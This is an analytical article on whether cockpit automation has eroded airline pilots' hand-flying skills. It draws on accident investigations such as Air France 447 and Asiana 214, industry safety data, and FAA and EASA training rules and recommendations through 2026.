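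Four months after the exercise, the pilot flying raised the nose and selected takeoff thrust, which is roughly how a pilot escapes trouble near the ground. The exercise may have influenced this response, but nothing on the voice recording confirms that.

Airbus had also given Air France reason to treat the problem as mild in cruise. In September 2008 the airline asked how its crews should apply the procedure. Airbus replied that pilots should perform the immediate actions only when safety was at risk, and that this was not the case in cruise. In November Air France told its A330 and A340 pilots about six recent losses of airspeed and gave them general advice, but did not repeat the procedure or say when to use it. A crew following this guidance would not have used the procedure at 2:10:05. Air France's version of the procedure had two parts, and a crew that skipped the first got no reminder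 in the second to switch off the flight director.

### Faded or never taught

The BEA describes the accident as a succession of events. After the icing, the pilot flying made unsuitable control inputs, and the crew did not connect the false speed readings with the appropriate procedure. The pilot monitoring was late to notice the deviation from the flight path, and the pilot flying corrected it too little. The crew did not recognize that they were approaching a stall, or that they were in one. The unsuitable inputs and the insufficient correction fit a problem with hand flying. Most of the rest came from not recognizing the situation, which takes cognitive skill.

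Some evidence suggests that the pilots' hand-flying skill had declined. In the 30 days before the accident, the three pilots had made one, two and three landings, no more than the out-of-practice long-haul captains in Haslbeck's simulator study. The pilot monitoring had flown the outward leg because he needed a landing to keep his qualification. The stop-to-stop stick movements look like the rough, effortful control that Ebbatson associated with a lack of practice. In 2006, an internal Air France safety commission had reviewed two decades of events and found that piloting ability was "sometimes weak" among long-haul pilots and pilots an airline had trained from scratch.

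The commission's finding doesn't show whether the pilots had lost their skill or never acquired it, however, because a pilot trained from scratch may never have been better. More landings would have taught these pilots little about flying at cruise altitude. Even US airline pilots who like to fly by hand stop doing so at about 18,000 feet. Both copilots had experienced roll control in alternate law only in simulator sessions years earlier, so we would expect rough handling from a novice or from someone out of practice.

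The copilots' careers suggest that they had never learned to fly large jets by hand without stall protection, rather than that they had lost the skill. The captain had flown the Caravelle, the A300 and an early Boeing 737 before the A330. Both copilots went from flying school to the A320, and every airliner they qualified on afterwards was an Airbus with normal law, so they had no earlier experience of flying without that protection. Bainbridge had warned in 1983 of a generation that would lack such experience.

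The exception is the basic principle that a pilot recovers from a stall by lowering the nose. Pilots learn this early, and the pilot flying also held a glider licence. He may have known it as well as ever but not realized that it applied. To find out whether his ability to recognize a stall had declined, somebody would have had to test him in 2004 and again in 2009.

The 13 other flights are the best objection to blaming training alone. Their crews were probably no better prepared, though the investigators did not establish this. If so, a gap in training cannot by itself explain why this crew pulled up. Surprise may also have contributed. The investigators argued that an immediate response works only if the pilot has rehearsed it until it is automatic and the first signs of trouble are clear and believable. This crew got a burst of alarms, a brief stall warning and speeds that made no sense.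 People react differently to such signals, and with little training to reduce the variation, an occasional crew will react badly.

So Flight 447 is weak evidence that automation erodes skill that pilots already have. It is better evidence for a related effect, in which automation handles a task so reliably that nobody teaches it any more. Extra landings would restore lost skill but would do little for skill that was never taught. The BEA made 41 recommendations to aviation authorities in several countries. They covered search and rescue, flight recorders, pilots' initial and recurrent training, the captain's relief, simulators and their exercises, cockpit design and the oversight of airlines. Regulators later changed the rules on pilot training.

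### The known fault in the probes, and two verdicts

Air France and Airbus had known for months that ice crystals could block these probes. Between May 2008 and March 2009, crews of the airline's A330s and A340s reported nine losses of reliable airspeed in cruise, seven of them with a stall warning. After the crash, Air France searched its flight data and found six more. The airline had repeatedly asked Airbus for a fix. Airbus first answered that a newer model of probe was unlikely to help, then reported on 15 April 2009 that the newer model seemed to perform much better. Air France decided to replace the probes on its whole long-haul fleet. The first new probes arrived on 26 May, six days before the crash, and the aircraft that flew as Flight 447 still had the old ones. AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) reports that the agency's own investigation found Airbus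 had known of problems with this type of probe since at least 2002.

Newer probes might have prevented the emergency, so the probes were a cause of the accident. But they do not explain why the pilots could not handle a fault that other crews had handled.

French courts have disagreed about how to weigh the two. Prosecutors accused Air France of not training its crews for iced-up probes, and Airbus of not doing enough to warn airlines or ensure that crews were trained. In April 2023 a Paris court acquitted both companies of manslaughter. It found that they had made mistakes, but that nobody could prove these had caused the crash. The ruling still recognized their civil liability (Bir, 2026, *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash*). The prosecutors had asked the court to drop the charges, but they then appealed the acquittal.

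The appeal trial ran for eight weeks between September and December 2025, and this time the prosecutors asked for convictions. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal found both companies guilty of involuntary manslaughter and fined each the maximum of €225,000. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) quotes the court as holding them "solely and entirely responsible". The presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the lower court had ignored the "causal chain" in which the pilots acted.

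The appeal court's reasoning supports the view that the companies failed to prepare the pilots more than the view that the pilots let their skill decline. But the judges were deciding whether the companies were criminally liable, and did not need to establish how well the copilots had once flown. The BEA does not assign blame. A French pilots' union welcomed the verdict, saying it would be unacceptable to hold the pilots alone responsible. The verdict may not be final, since AP reports that both companies said they would appeal, Airbus to France's highest court.

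## Whether lost skill shows in other accidents and in safety data

Air France 447 is a single crash, and its pilots may never have had the skill they lacked that night. People who believe automation erodes skill also point to other accidents, especially Asiana Airlines Flight 214, which crashed at San Francisco in 2013. Investigators of that crash concluded that more manual flying would probably have helped.

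### Asiana 214 and the autothrottle that let go

On 6 July 2013, in good visibility, an Asiana Boeing 777 from Seoul hit the seawall short of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014), describes how the crew let the aircraft get too high, then too low and too slow.

A controller had told the crew to keep 180 knots until five nautical miles from the runway. The correct approach speed was 137 knots, so they had to lose 43 knots over the last few miles while also descending. By our calculation, slowing by that much means losing as much energy as descending another 600 feet. The aircraft was also well above the normal three-degree path five miles out.

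To descend faster, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode called flight level change, which takes the aircraft to the altitude set on the control panel. The aircraft was below that altitude, so it started to climb. He disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into HOLD mode, in which it no longer controls airspeed. The pilot flying, the pilot monitoring and an observer in the cockpit all missed the change.

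Roger Cox, an NTSB investigator who worked on the crash, has explained that HOLD lets a pilot adjust the thrust briefly without disengaging the autothrottle. The autothrottle detects that the pilot is moving the levers and stops moving them itself. On older aircraft, the pilot had to disengage it first. That was less convenient, but a pilot who has just disengaged the autothrottle is more likely to remember that it is not controlling the speed.

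Asiana's procedures required a stable approach by 500 feet. At that height the speed looked right at 137 knots, but it was dropping rapidly, the thrust levers were at idle, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of 700. The crew should have broken off the landing, and had roughly half a minute before the aircraft would reach the ground. The aircraft sank below the path, and the pilot flying pulled the nose up, which slowed it further. According to AIN's *Asiana 214*, a low-speed alert sounded about 11 seconds before impact, and the instructor in the right seat pushed the thrust levers forward four seconds later. When the crew tried to climb away, the aircraft was below 100 feet and could no longer do so.

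Asiana's policy emphasized full use of automation. Aviation Week's *Trapped by Automation Policy* notes that the policy allowed some manual flying, but that pilots almost always flew with the autopilot and autothrottle engaged. NTSB staff found that they usually left the autopilot on down to 1,000 feet. Flight Safety Foundation quotes Cox as saying that the pilot flying had never made a visual approach in a 777 without a glide slope, except in a simulator, and felt stressed about it.

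NTSB staff also noted that he stopped trimming the aircraft below 170 knots. Trimming sets the aircraft to hold a chosen speed without any force on the controls. Without it, the controls need a harder pull as the aircraft slows, which should have warned him that the speed was falling.

### What the Board attributed to lack of practice

The Board's probable cause has four parts: the crew mismanaged the descent, the pilot flying unintentionally switched off automatic speed control, the crew did not monitor airspeed adequately, and they were late to break off the landing. The Board also listed five contributing factors:

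- Boeing's documents and Asiana's training did not adequately describe a complex autothrottle and autopilot system.
- The crew communicated about those systems in nonstandard ways.
- The pilot flying had too little training in planning and flying visual approaches.
- The instructor supervised him inadequately.
- The crew were tired.

Neither list includes lack of manual practice, although the point about visual approaches comes close. The NTSB raised it separately, among the safety issues. It judged that with more opportunity to fly the 777 by hand during training, the pilot would "most likely" have used trim better, noticed the falling speed and added power. It recommended that Asiana allow more manual flight in training and on ordinary flights.

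This judgement is about practice the pilot never had, not skill he had lost on the 777, since he was still a captain in training on that aircraft. He may have lost general hand-flying skill on earlier aircraft. The staff described him as "experienced but lacked critical flying skills", but they had no earlier measurement to compare with. Aviation Week's *Asiana Flight 214* reports that the Board did not attribute the errors to incompetence, and that the pilots' certification and qualification "were not factors". Fully qualified pilots can still fly poorly by hand, and all of Ebbatson's weaker pilots had just passed a licence check.

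Robert Sumwalt, a Board member and former airline pilot, emphasized a different problem. According to AOPA, a US pilots' association, he thought the pilot expected the aircraft to do something it wasn't designed to do. If so, a pilot with excellent hand control could have made the same mistake. Practice might still have helped indirectly, because a pilot who often flies without the autothrottle gets used to checking the speed every few seconds.

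A small difference in how the crew set the flight director switches would have avoided the crash. Asiana pilots had an informal practice of turning both flight directors off for a visual approach and then turning the pilot monitoring's back on. This crew never had both off at the same time. If they had, the autothrottle would have gone back to controlling the speed and held 137 knots. A rested crew, a more experienced instructor or an earlier alert might also have prevented the accident. Because any one of these changes might have been enough, we can't say how much of the crash was due to lack of practice.

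### AirAsia 8501 and Colgan 3407

In December 2014 an AirAsia Airbus A320 flying from Surabaya to Singapore stalled and fell into the Java Sea, killing all 162 people on board. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found that a cracked solder joint had repeatedly triggered a warning about the system that limits rudder movement. The crew followed the procedure the first three times. After the fourth warning, judging by the flight recorder, someone reset the circuit breakers of the computers involved. The autopilot disconnected, the aircraft lost its stall protection, and it rolled to 54 degrees before anyone moved the controls. The copilot then pulled back and kept pulling after the aircraft had stalled.

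The accident closely resembles Air France 447 and is similarly hard to interpret. The airline had not trained its A320 pilots to recover from such upsets because, according to the training manual, the aircraft's protections made this unnecessary. The pilots could not have lost skills from A320 training they never received, but stall recovery is a basic skill that they would have learned earlier and could have lost.

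Colgan Air Flight 3407 is weaker evidence that automation eroded flying skill. The turboprop crashed near Buffalo, New York, in February 2009, killing 50 people. The crew let the airspeed fall, and when the stick shaker activated to warn of a stall, the captain pulled back on the control column. The NTSB named his response as the probable cause. It listed poor monitoring of the speed, unnecessary conversation, the captain's management of the flight, and the airline's procedures for choosing speeds in icing conditions as contributing factors, but not automation dependence. The aircraft had no autothrottle, so these pilots set thrust by hand on every flight. The captain had also failed several flight checks.

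We learn more about monitoring from the crash. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, reports that the NTSB concluded the crew's errors showed the need for specific training in active monitoring. The airline's course on crew teamwork had not covered those skills.

### Counting handling errors in 26 accidents

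Individual crashes can't show how common a problem is. The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), a joint FAA and industry update of the FAA's 1996 study, looks for patterns across many events. It uses four main collections, each with its own bias.

| Source | Cases | How a case got in | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident reports, worldwide | 26 | Relevant to managing the flight path, after the 1996 study, final report available by July 2009 | The pilots often could not give their own account |
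| Major incident reports, worldwide | 20 | Same criteria, but not serious enough to count as an accident | Includes only events that led to a formal investigation |
| US pilots' own safety reports | 734 | Keyword search, then review of reports from 2001 to 2007 | Pilots choose what to report, and write from memory |
| Observed ordinary flights, worldwide | 9,155 | Trained observers audited a sample of each airline's flights | Emergencies are rare |

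The cut-off date excluded Air France 447, Colgan 3407, Asiana 214 and AirAsia 8501, so the group's count is independent of those four crashes.

The group found a manual handling error in more than 60% of the accident reports, or at least 16 of the 26. This is weaker evidence of lost hand-flying skill than it sounds, because the definition of such an error was broad. It included deviations in height, direction or speed while flying by hand, but also wrong settings for flaps, brakes or power, missing a taxiway, and failing to stop short of a runway.

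Some of what the group listed as handling errors were really failures to monitor or understand the automation, such as mismanaging the autothrottle, not keeping track of speed, and not taking over after the autopilot disconnected, sometimes because nobody had noticed the disconnection. Asiana 214 would have counted as a handling error under this definition, however well the pilot could fly by hand.

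The group also looked at which other factors tended to appear alongside handling errors in the accidents. These included difficulty flying by hand just after the automation had been in control, poor understanding of the automation, inadequate training and poor crew coordination. We would expect the link with the switch to hand flying if automation left pilots out of practice, but also if they were surprised or had never been taught what to do next.

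The group interviewed 11 airlines and other operators, six manufacturers and a training organization. Almost all of them raised a possible decline in manual skill, but few had direct evidence because companies usually don't collect data on it.

An older count also makes the 60% harder to interpret. The Inspector General cites a 1994 NTSB study that found monitoring errors in 31 of 37 US airline accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew's actions played a part. Human error was already common in accident reports then, when many airliners had little automation, so a high percentage today does not by itself show that automation is responsible.

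### The flights that never become accidents

Accident reports leave out the crews who had the same problem and coped. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group found equipment malfunctions in 15% of the accidents, 20% of ordinary flights and more than half of the major incidents. The group described those incidents as cases where pilots had successfully dealt with the malfunction. Someone who read only the accident reports would think malfunctions were a minor problem and miss most of the evidence about how well pilots handle them.

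A similar caution applies to unstable approaches. On the observed flights, 87% of them ended in a normal landing, and another 10% in a safe landing that exceeded some limit, such as touching down slightly long. An approach like Asiana's usually ends without harm, so finding one in an accident report is weak evidence of how dangerous such approaches are.

In the remaining 3% the crew broke off the landing, and 98% of those crews exceeded some limit as they climbed away, such as the maximum speed for the flaps. This fits the trouble Casner's pilots had with speed in a raw-data missed approach. It may be the best evidence in the airline data that pilots are weak at a manoeuvre they rarely fly. But the group gave no earlier figure for comparison, and the manoeuvre is hard even for pilots who practise it often.

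The working group complained that almost nobody records successful recoveries, except spectacular ones such as the 2009 ditching of a US Airways A320 in the Hudson River. The 13 earlier crews who got through the same fault as Air France 447 are known only because investigators searched for them.

To find out whether faded skill makes accidents more likely, researchers would need to know how common it is among all crews, as well as among crews that crash. If $p_a$ is the share of accident flights whose pilots have faded skill and $p$ is the share of all flights, then the risk for those pilots relative to everyone else is

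$$R = \frac{p_a/(1-p_a)}{p/(1-p)}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $p_a$ is 60%. If $p$, the share of all flights whose pilots have faded skill, is 20%, those flights are six times as likely to crash as the others. If $p$ is also 60%, faded skill makes no difference. If $p$ is 80%, pilots with faded skill are safer, perhaps because they fly better-equipped aircraft. Nobody has measured $p$, and the working group's 60% cannot be used as $p_a$ because it counts errors, not lost skill.

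### What the FAA knew about hand flying

Auditors at the DOT Office of Inspector General found that the FAA had no method for determining how often airline pilots flew by hand, let alone how well. Senior FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time, but said no industry-wide analysis supported the estimate.

Even if the average were accurate, it would hide the large differences between crews and wouldn't separate raw-data flying from following the flight director.

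The auditors visited nine airlines, chosen at random from 81. Only two had analysed their data to find out how much their pilots used the autopilot. Two of the nine discouraged hand flying under normal conditions. One of these allowed it in "low-threat" environments, but its managers said their pilots rarely if ever flew in such environments.

Training records were no more informative, since none of the initial simulator programmes the auditors reviewed specified how much time pilots should spend on manual flying. Checks may not reveal lost manual skill either. A pilot who carried out evaluations for the FAA told the auditors that most pilots switch on the autopilot as soon as they can, to reduce the chance of making a mistake while being graded.

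Nine airlines, several of them small, are too few to give a precise picture of the industry. But the main finding, that in 2016 the FAA could not say whether pilots were flying by hand more or less than before, does not depend on the sample. Without knowing that, the FAA could not have linked a change in hand flying to a change in accidents.

### How large a claim the data support

Accidents became much rarer as automation spread. In 1998 the US government and industry set out to cut the country's airline fatality rate by 80% within a decade, and in 2007 they reported an 83% fall. Their working group credited many things besides automation, including better training and procedures.

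This does not rule out a loss of skill. If automation made emergencies that need a skilled pilot ten times rarer, but made pilots twice as likely to mishandle them, accidents of that kind would still fall by 80%. Passengers would be much safer overall, even though a crew facing such an emergency would be in more danger than earlier crews were.

Falling accident rates can also make handling seem to be getting worse when it isn't. If handling errors play a part in four of ten accidents, their share is 40%. If terrain warnings then prevent four of the other six, the share rises to 67%, although there are still only four handling accidents. The working group wrote that the problem "may be escalating" because such accidents kept happening. To show this, it would have needed the number of handling accidents per flight over time, using the same definition throughout.

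The 60% is best read as a rough upper limit on the share of those 26 accidents in which lost hand-control skill could have played a part. Investigators may have overlooked a few cases, but the figure also includes slips, misunderstandings and skills the pilots had never learned. The accident evidence doesn't show that the share is above zero, because none of the investigations into the four crashes showed that the pilots had once had the missing skill and then lost it. The Asiana investigators' "most likely" finding applies only to one pilot on one approach. Industry-wide data show that any extra risk from lost skill has been too small to stop flying from becoming safer. The evidence that pilots' skill declines at all still comes mainly from the simulator studies.

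## What regulators require and what they only recommend

Despite the simulator evidence, neither the FAA nor EASA requires airline pilots to fly by hand for a set number of hours each month. Both require pilots to fly certain manoeuvres by hand in simulator training and checks, but they only encourage hand flying on ordinary flights. An airline can therefore tell its pilots to leave the autopilot on from just after takeoff until shortly before landing.

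### What US pilots must fly by hand in a simulator

The main US rule is section 121.423 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, *Pilots*, as of July 2026). It requires airlines to train every pilot in the exercises below, for each type of aircraft, in a high-grade full flight simulator. If an airline is short of simulators, the FAA can let it use another method for up to 12 months at a time.

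| Exercise | Repeat at least every | What the pilot practises |
|---|---|---|
| Slow flight | 24 months | Handling the aircraft just above the speed that triggers the stall warning |
| Loss of reliable airspeed | 24 months | Flying by nose angle and thrust alone |
| Instrument departure and arrival | 24 months | Ordinary climbs and descents without the autopilot |
| Upset recovery | 24 months | Returning from an extreme nose or bank angle, or an unsafe speed |
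| Recovery from a full stall, and from the stick pusher if the aircraft has one | 24 months | Lowering the nose, with an instructor's guidance |
| Recovery from a bounced landing | 36 months | Regaining control after the aircraft bounces off the runway |

A stick pusher is a device that pushes the control column forward to keep the aircraft from stalling.

An airline could satisfy the regulation's wording without giving pilots all the practice they might need. The regulation does not require pilots to switch off the flight director for the departure and arrival, so a pilot could fly both by following its bars, which probably gives little practice in scanning the instruments. It also does not specify the altitude at which pilots must practise losing reliable airspeed readings. Air France's pilots had trained for that fault as it might occur just after takeoff, but they met it at 35,000 feet.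 However, the FAA must approve each airline's training programme, so its inspectors can ask for more than the regulation's minimum.

The FAA's *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013) requires airlines to train pilots to recover from a full stall or an upset, which the FAA had never required before. The crash of Colgan Air Flight 3407 prompted much of the rule. The FAA had proposed a broad rewrite of its training rules a month before the crash, and in August 2010 Congress ordered it to require stall and upset recovery training. The rule took effect on 12 March 2014 and gave airlines five years to comply with the new flight training, so the requirement became binding on all airlines in March 2019, ten years after the crash.

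Most of the rule was not a response to automation. The FAA identified 11 accidents between 1988 and 2009, with 601 deaths in total, that the new training might have prevented or made less severe. Four of them account for 496 of those deaths by our count, and none is a clear case of skill lost to automation:

- At Colgan, the captain pulled back when the stall warning went off, in an aircraft without an autothrottle.
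- On American Airlines Flight 587 in 2001, the copilot's violent rudder movements broke off the vertical tail.
- On USAir Flight 427 in 1994, the rudder moved to its limit, most likely in the opposite direction to the one the pilots commanded.
- On Comair Flight 5191 in 2006, the crew took off from the wrong runway.

Investigators of the Flight 587 crash found that one of the airline's simulator exercises may have led the copilot to overestimate the effects of another aircraft's wake and taught him to react too aggressively. The FAA therefore also required airlines to teach simulator instructors where simulators stop being realistic.

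The requirement to fly a departure and an arrival by hand is the part of the rule aimed most directly at automation. Appendix E of the regulations, for training, and Appendix F, for checks, already required both but let pilots use the autopilot. The FAA added the hand-flying requirement because it thought continuous use of automation could weaken a pilot's ability to recover the aircraft quickly. Nobody commented on this proposal.

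A pilots' union objected to the first version of the slow-flight exercise, in which pilots would have flown at speeds where the stall warning sounds continuously. The union argued that pilots would learn to ignore the warning. The FAA agreed and raised the target speed. The concern was realistic, because crews who lost their airspeed readings in cruise had already tended to doubt their stall warnings.

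Examiners do not grade every exercise. The FAA proposed testing pilots on upset recovery and full-stall recovery but dropped both tests. So many variables affect an upset that examiners would have trouble defining a successful recovery. A full-stall test would require pilots to fly past early warnings that they should act on at once. Pilots must still show on a check that they respond correctly to an approaching stall.

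Under the appendices, pilots must also fly a takeoff with a simulated engine failure and an instrument approach by hand with one engine out. These exercises are demanding, but pilots know they are coming. In its 2022 circular, the FAA warned that such familiar, repetitive exercises may not measure a pilot's underlying skill. Ebbatson's study supports the warning, because even its weaker pilots had just passed their licence check. The FAA suggested that airlines add surprises, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out, without the flight director, the autothrottle or a controller's guidance. The pilot flying Asiana 214 would have benefited from that kind of practice.

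### Three takeoffs and landings in 90 days

The closest thing to a quota in the US rules is the landing-recency rule, section 121.439 (eCFR, *Pilot qualification*). An airline may use a pilot only if they have made at least three takeoffs and three landings in the past 90 days in the type of aircraft they will fly.

The legal minimum of three landings in 90 days is very little practice. The long-haul captains who flew less accurately in Haslbeck's 2014 study averaged 3.4 landings in 30 days, more than three times the minimum rate. At about three minutes of hand flying per flight, as in the example of an ordinary flight, the minimum comes to about nine minutes in three months. The rule does not specify how much of each approach the pilot must fly by hand.

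The pilot can also make all the takeoffs and landings in a simulator, which can be of a lower grade than the one for the stall and upset exercises. A pilot who has missed the deadline has to make three takeoffs and landings supervised by a check pilot, in the aircraft or a simulator. These must include a takeoff with a failed engine, a landing from an instrument approach to the lowest limits the airline may use, and a landing to a full stop. According to FLYING Magazine's *Do airline crews have the same recency requirements as GA pilots?*, relief pilots on international flights routinely do this in the simulator, and many domestic pilots had to do it during the pandemic.

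So a long-haul relief pilot can fly legally without having landed the real aircraft for many months. The rule keeps pilots from losing all contact with landing, but it doesn't ensure that they stay good at it.

### What the FAA recommends for ordinary flights

Since 2013 the FAA has published three non-binding documents that encourage airlines to let pilots fly by hand on passenger flights.

The first, the FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), is a one-page safety alert. It reports that a recent analysis of flights, incidents and accidents had identified an increase in manual handling errors, but it gives no figures and does not name the analysis, so readers cannot check the claim. The FAA asked airlines to make sure that pilots had opportunities to practise, for example when workload was low. It also suggested that they practise outside the high-altitude airspace where aircraft fly only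 1,000 feet apart vertically. Airliners normally cruise in that airspace, so pilots who follow this advice depend on the simulator to practise hand flying at the altitude where Air France 447 got into trouble.

The second alert, the FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (May 2017), gave airlines much more specific advice. It recommended that they encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions permit, including, at least periodically, the whole departure and arrival and potentially the whole flight. It also recommended allowing several combinations of flight director, autopilot and autothrottle, including raw-data flying. The captain should decide case by case, considering the weather, traffic, time of day, fatigue, the crew's experience and the condition of the aircraft. The FAA advised against blanket policies such as never flying by hand at night.

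The third document is AC 120-123, the circular on flightpath management that the FAA issued in November 2022. It states that its contents do not have the force of law. *Update on U.S. Flight Path Management Advisory Circular* (2022), a paper that the United States presented to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets global aviation standards, traces the circular back to the FAA's 1996 study. A joint FAA and industry group updated that study in 2013, an advisory committee began making recommendations in 2015, and the FAA released a draft for comment in February 2022.

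The circular repeats most of the 2017 advice on ordinary flights and adds some for particular problems. The FAA warned that pilots may retain less skill if their airlines require too much automation. It asked for specific policies to give pilots in enlarged long-haul crews regular hands-on flying from a control seat, because three or four of them share few takeoffs and landings. It also said airlines should plan how pilots regain skill after an absence, and should test their pilots in unexpected situations as well as on the standard manoeuvres. It wanted the unexpected situations included because, in accident and incident reports, handling errors in abnormal situations were related to weak cognitive skills, which fits the errors Casner's pilots made.

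The FAA made more cautious claims in 2022 than in 2013. It called the degradation of manual flying skill a "potential vulnerability" and did not repeat its earlier statement that errors were increasing.

### Why the FAA advises against quotas

In both 2017 and 2022, the FAA told airlines to avoid quotas for hand flying, such as "at least 10 hours a month". The 2017 alert made an exception for quotas based on scientific evidence, which the 2022 circular narrowed to "validated scientific evidence".

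The FAA did not explain its objection further, but a rough calculation shows the problem with its example. A pilot who makes 250 two-hour flights a year is the pilot flying on about ten of them a month. Hand-flying for three minutes per flight adds up to half an hour a month, and even twenty minutes per flight adds up to only about three and a half hours. To match the example, a long-haul captain with 3.4 landings a month would have to hand-fly for about three hours on each of those flights, mostly in cruise, where the FAA does not suggest practising.

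An hours quota would also measure the wrong thing. The FAA defines manual flight as controlling pitch, bank, yaw "and/or thrust" by hand, so a pilot who sets the thrust while the autopilot steers counts as flying manually. An hour of that would count the same as an hour following the flight director or an hour on raw data, although only raw-data flying exercises the full instrument scan. A quota of raw-data approaches would be better, but a regulator would need to know how many are enough, and the studies of recent practice show only that pilots who practice more tend to fly more accurately.

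The argument for a quota is that airlines can easily ignore encouragement. The FAA's "at least periodically" could mean every week or once a year, and an airline that does nothing breaks no rule. Two of the nine airlines in the Inspector General's 2016 audit discouraged hand flying in normal conditions, although the FAA had asked airlines to promote it in its first alert. The FAA's condition is also hard to meet, because nobody can validate a quota without knowing how much pilots hand-fly now, and the FAA did not collect that information when the auditors asked for it.

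### Where EASA is more cautious

European rules also set standards for simulator checks, such as the one-dot limit on an instrument approach. For ordinary flights, EASA relies on safety bulletin 2013-05, first issued in April 2013 and revised in June 2025. The bulletin is not mandatory either. EASA can issue a binding safety directive, but judged that the problem did not warrant one.

EASA reports that European airlines' policies range from requiring full automation except during takeoff and landing to encouraging pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. Pilots with the same licence can therefore get very different amounts of practice at manual flying, depending on which airline employs them. The bulletin leaves both policies lawful.

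EASA recommends the FAA's circular as a source for airlines writing their policies, but is more cautious about practising manual flying with passengers on board. It notes that the circular suggests extensive manual flight may be possible in normal operations, and asks for a careful assessment of the conditions before pilots practise on commercial flights. EASA wants airlines to describe the conditions and procedures in their operating manuals, whereas the FAA relies more on the captain's judgement.

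The disagreement is about a trade-off. Practice on real flights helps to keep a skill alive for the rare emergency that needs it, but each practice session makes an ordinary flight slightly riskier, because the pilot flies less precisely than the autopilot and has less attention left for everything else. Suppose an emergency that needs hand flying occurs on a fraction $f$ of flights. Without regular practice, the crew's chance of crashing in that emergency is $m_0$, and with practice it is $m_1$. If practice adds an average accident risk of $r$ to each flight, it makes flying safer overall when

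$$f\,(m_0 - m_1) > r$$

With invented numbers, if the emergency happens once in 100,000 flights and practice cuts the chance of crashing from 4% to 2%, practice prevents one accident in every five million flights. It is then worthwhile only if the hand flying causes fewer accidents than that. Neither regulator has published an estimate of any of these quantities. The FAA's position makes sense if hand flying adds very little risk when captains choose the right moments, and EASA's makes sense if captains sometimes choose badly.

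Both regulators try to keep $r$ small by telling airlines to consider the weather, the traffic, the workload and the crew's experience. But pilots who fly by hand only on calm, quiet days get little practice at handling the bad weather and high workload that often come with emergencies. If airlines take experience into account, new first officers, who have the least skill to fall back on, may get the fewest chances to fly by hand.

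After Asiana 214 crashed, the NTSB recommended that the airline allow more manual flight. But the pilot was already flying by hand, with passengers on board and an instructor beside him, when he let the speed fall. An airline reading the accident report could reasonably decide to give its pilots more manual practice on ordinary flights, or to give them more in the simulator first.

EASA recommends that airlines use flight data monitoring to decide how much hand flying to allow, by tracking how often, how far and in what pattern flights deviate from the airline's normal precision. This data will show the drawbacks of hand flying more clearly than its benefits. An airline that allows more hand flying should expect more small deviations straight away, but emergencies are so rare that the data will hardly ever show whether its pilots would cope better in one. A manager who looked only at the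 deviations would tend to restrict hand flying. The airline could get some evidence about the benefit by comparing how smoothly pilots take over from the autopilot before and after a policy change.

### Changes in 2026

In 2026, neither the FAA nor EASA appears to have introduced a hand-flying requirement for ordinary flights. The US simulator and landing rules on eCFR in July 2026 had last changed in June 2024, and the FAA lists its 2022 circular as active.

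The main European change this year concerns simulators. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/781, authorities will assess training devices by what each one can do, instead of sorting them into fixed types. Airlines and flight schools will be able to choose the device that best suits each training goal, and the rules cover newer equipment such as extended-reality headsets. EASA's announcement, reproduced in Italian in MD80.it's *L'EASA modernizza le flight simulation training devices rules per supportare l'innovazione* (2026), does not mention any new requirement for hand flying. The change might make practice cheaper if simpler devices prove good enough for some of it. EASA plans its first information session for December 2026.

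According to AVweb's *FAA Wants Action On Declining Pilot Skills*, the FAA formally asked ICAO to address the decline in manual flying skills, and named airlines' requirements to use automation as one of the causes. Massy-Beresford and Broderick's *ICAO Study* reports that an ICAO working group later concluded that many pilots rely too much on automation and lack fundamental hand-flying skills. IFATCA (2026), the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, lists "automation dependency" among the subjects that ICAO's Flight Operations Panel discussed in 2025. But the 2026 amendments to pilot licensing standards in ICAO's *Air Navigation Work Programme* concern private licences, new kinds of aircraft such as electric ones, and helicopter crews.

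Manufacturers are automating one of the last phases that pilots fly by hand. *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System* (Daleo, 2026) reports that in October the FAA proposed special conditions for a system that Embraer bills as the first automated takeoff for commercial passenger jets. The proposal deals with how much runway the aircraft needs if the speed at which the nose comes up varies. If the FAA approves the system, pilots who use it will lose some of the few minutes they fly by hand on an ordinary flight. The landing-recency rule might not make up for the loss, because it requires a number of takeoffs but doesn't specify how much of each one the pilot must fly by hand.

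## Whether practice works, and why pilots get little of it

Pilots who practise in a simulator get better at what they practise. It is less clear whether the improvement carries over to an unexpected emergency or lasts until the next session. On ordinary flights, pilots have several reasons not to practise.

### The same emergency without the announcement

*The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (Casner, Geven and Williams, 2013) reports a simulator test of 18 working Boeing 747 pilots. Every pilot responded correctly to each emergency when it was staged the way airlines stage it in training. When the same emergencies happened in circumstances that pilots do not usually meet in training, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors. Geven, an airline pilot, explained in *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the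 Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, that ordinary drills leave out the step of recognizing an emergency. A pilot who knows that the next exercise is a stall only has to remember the response.

The second set of emergencies was both unfamiliar and unexpected, so either could have caused the errors. *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) also pointed out that Casner's team did not report checking whether the pilots were surprised. Landman, a researcher at the Dutch institute TNO and Delft University of Technology, therefore gave 20 airline pilots the same stall twice, once when they expected it and once when they didn't.

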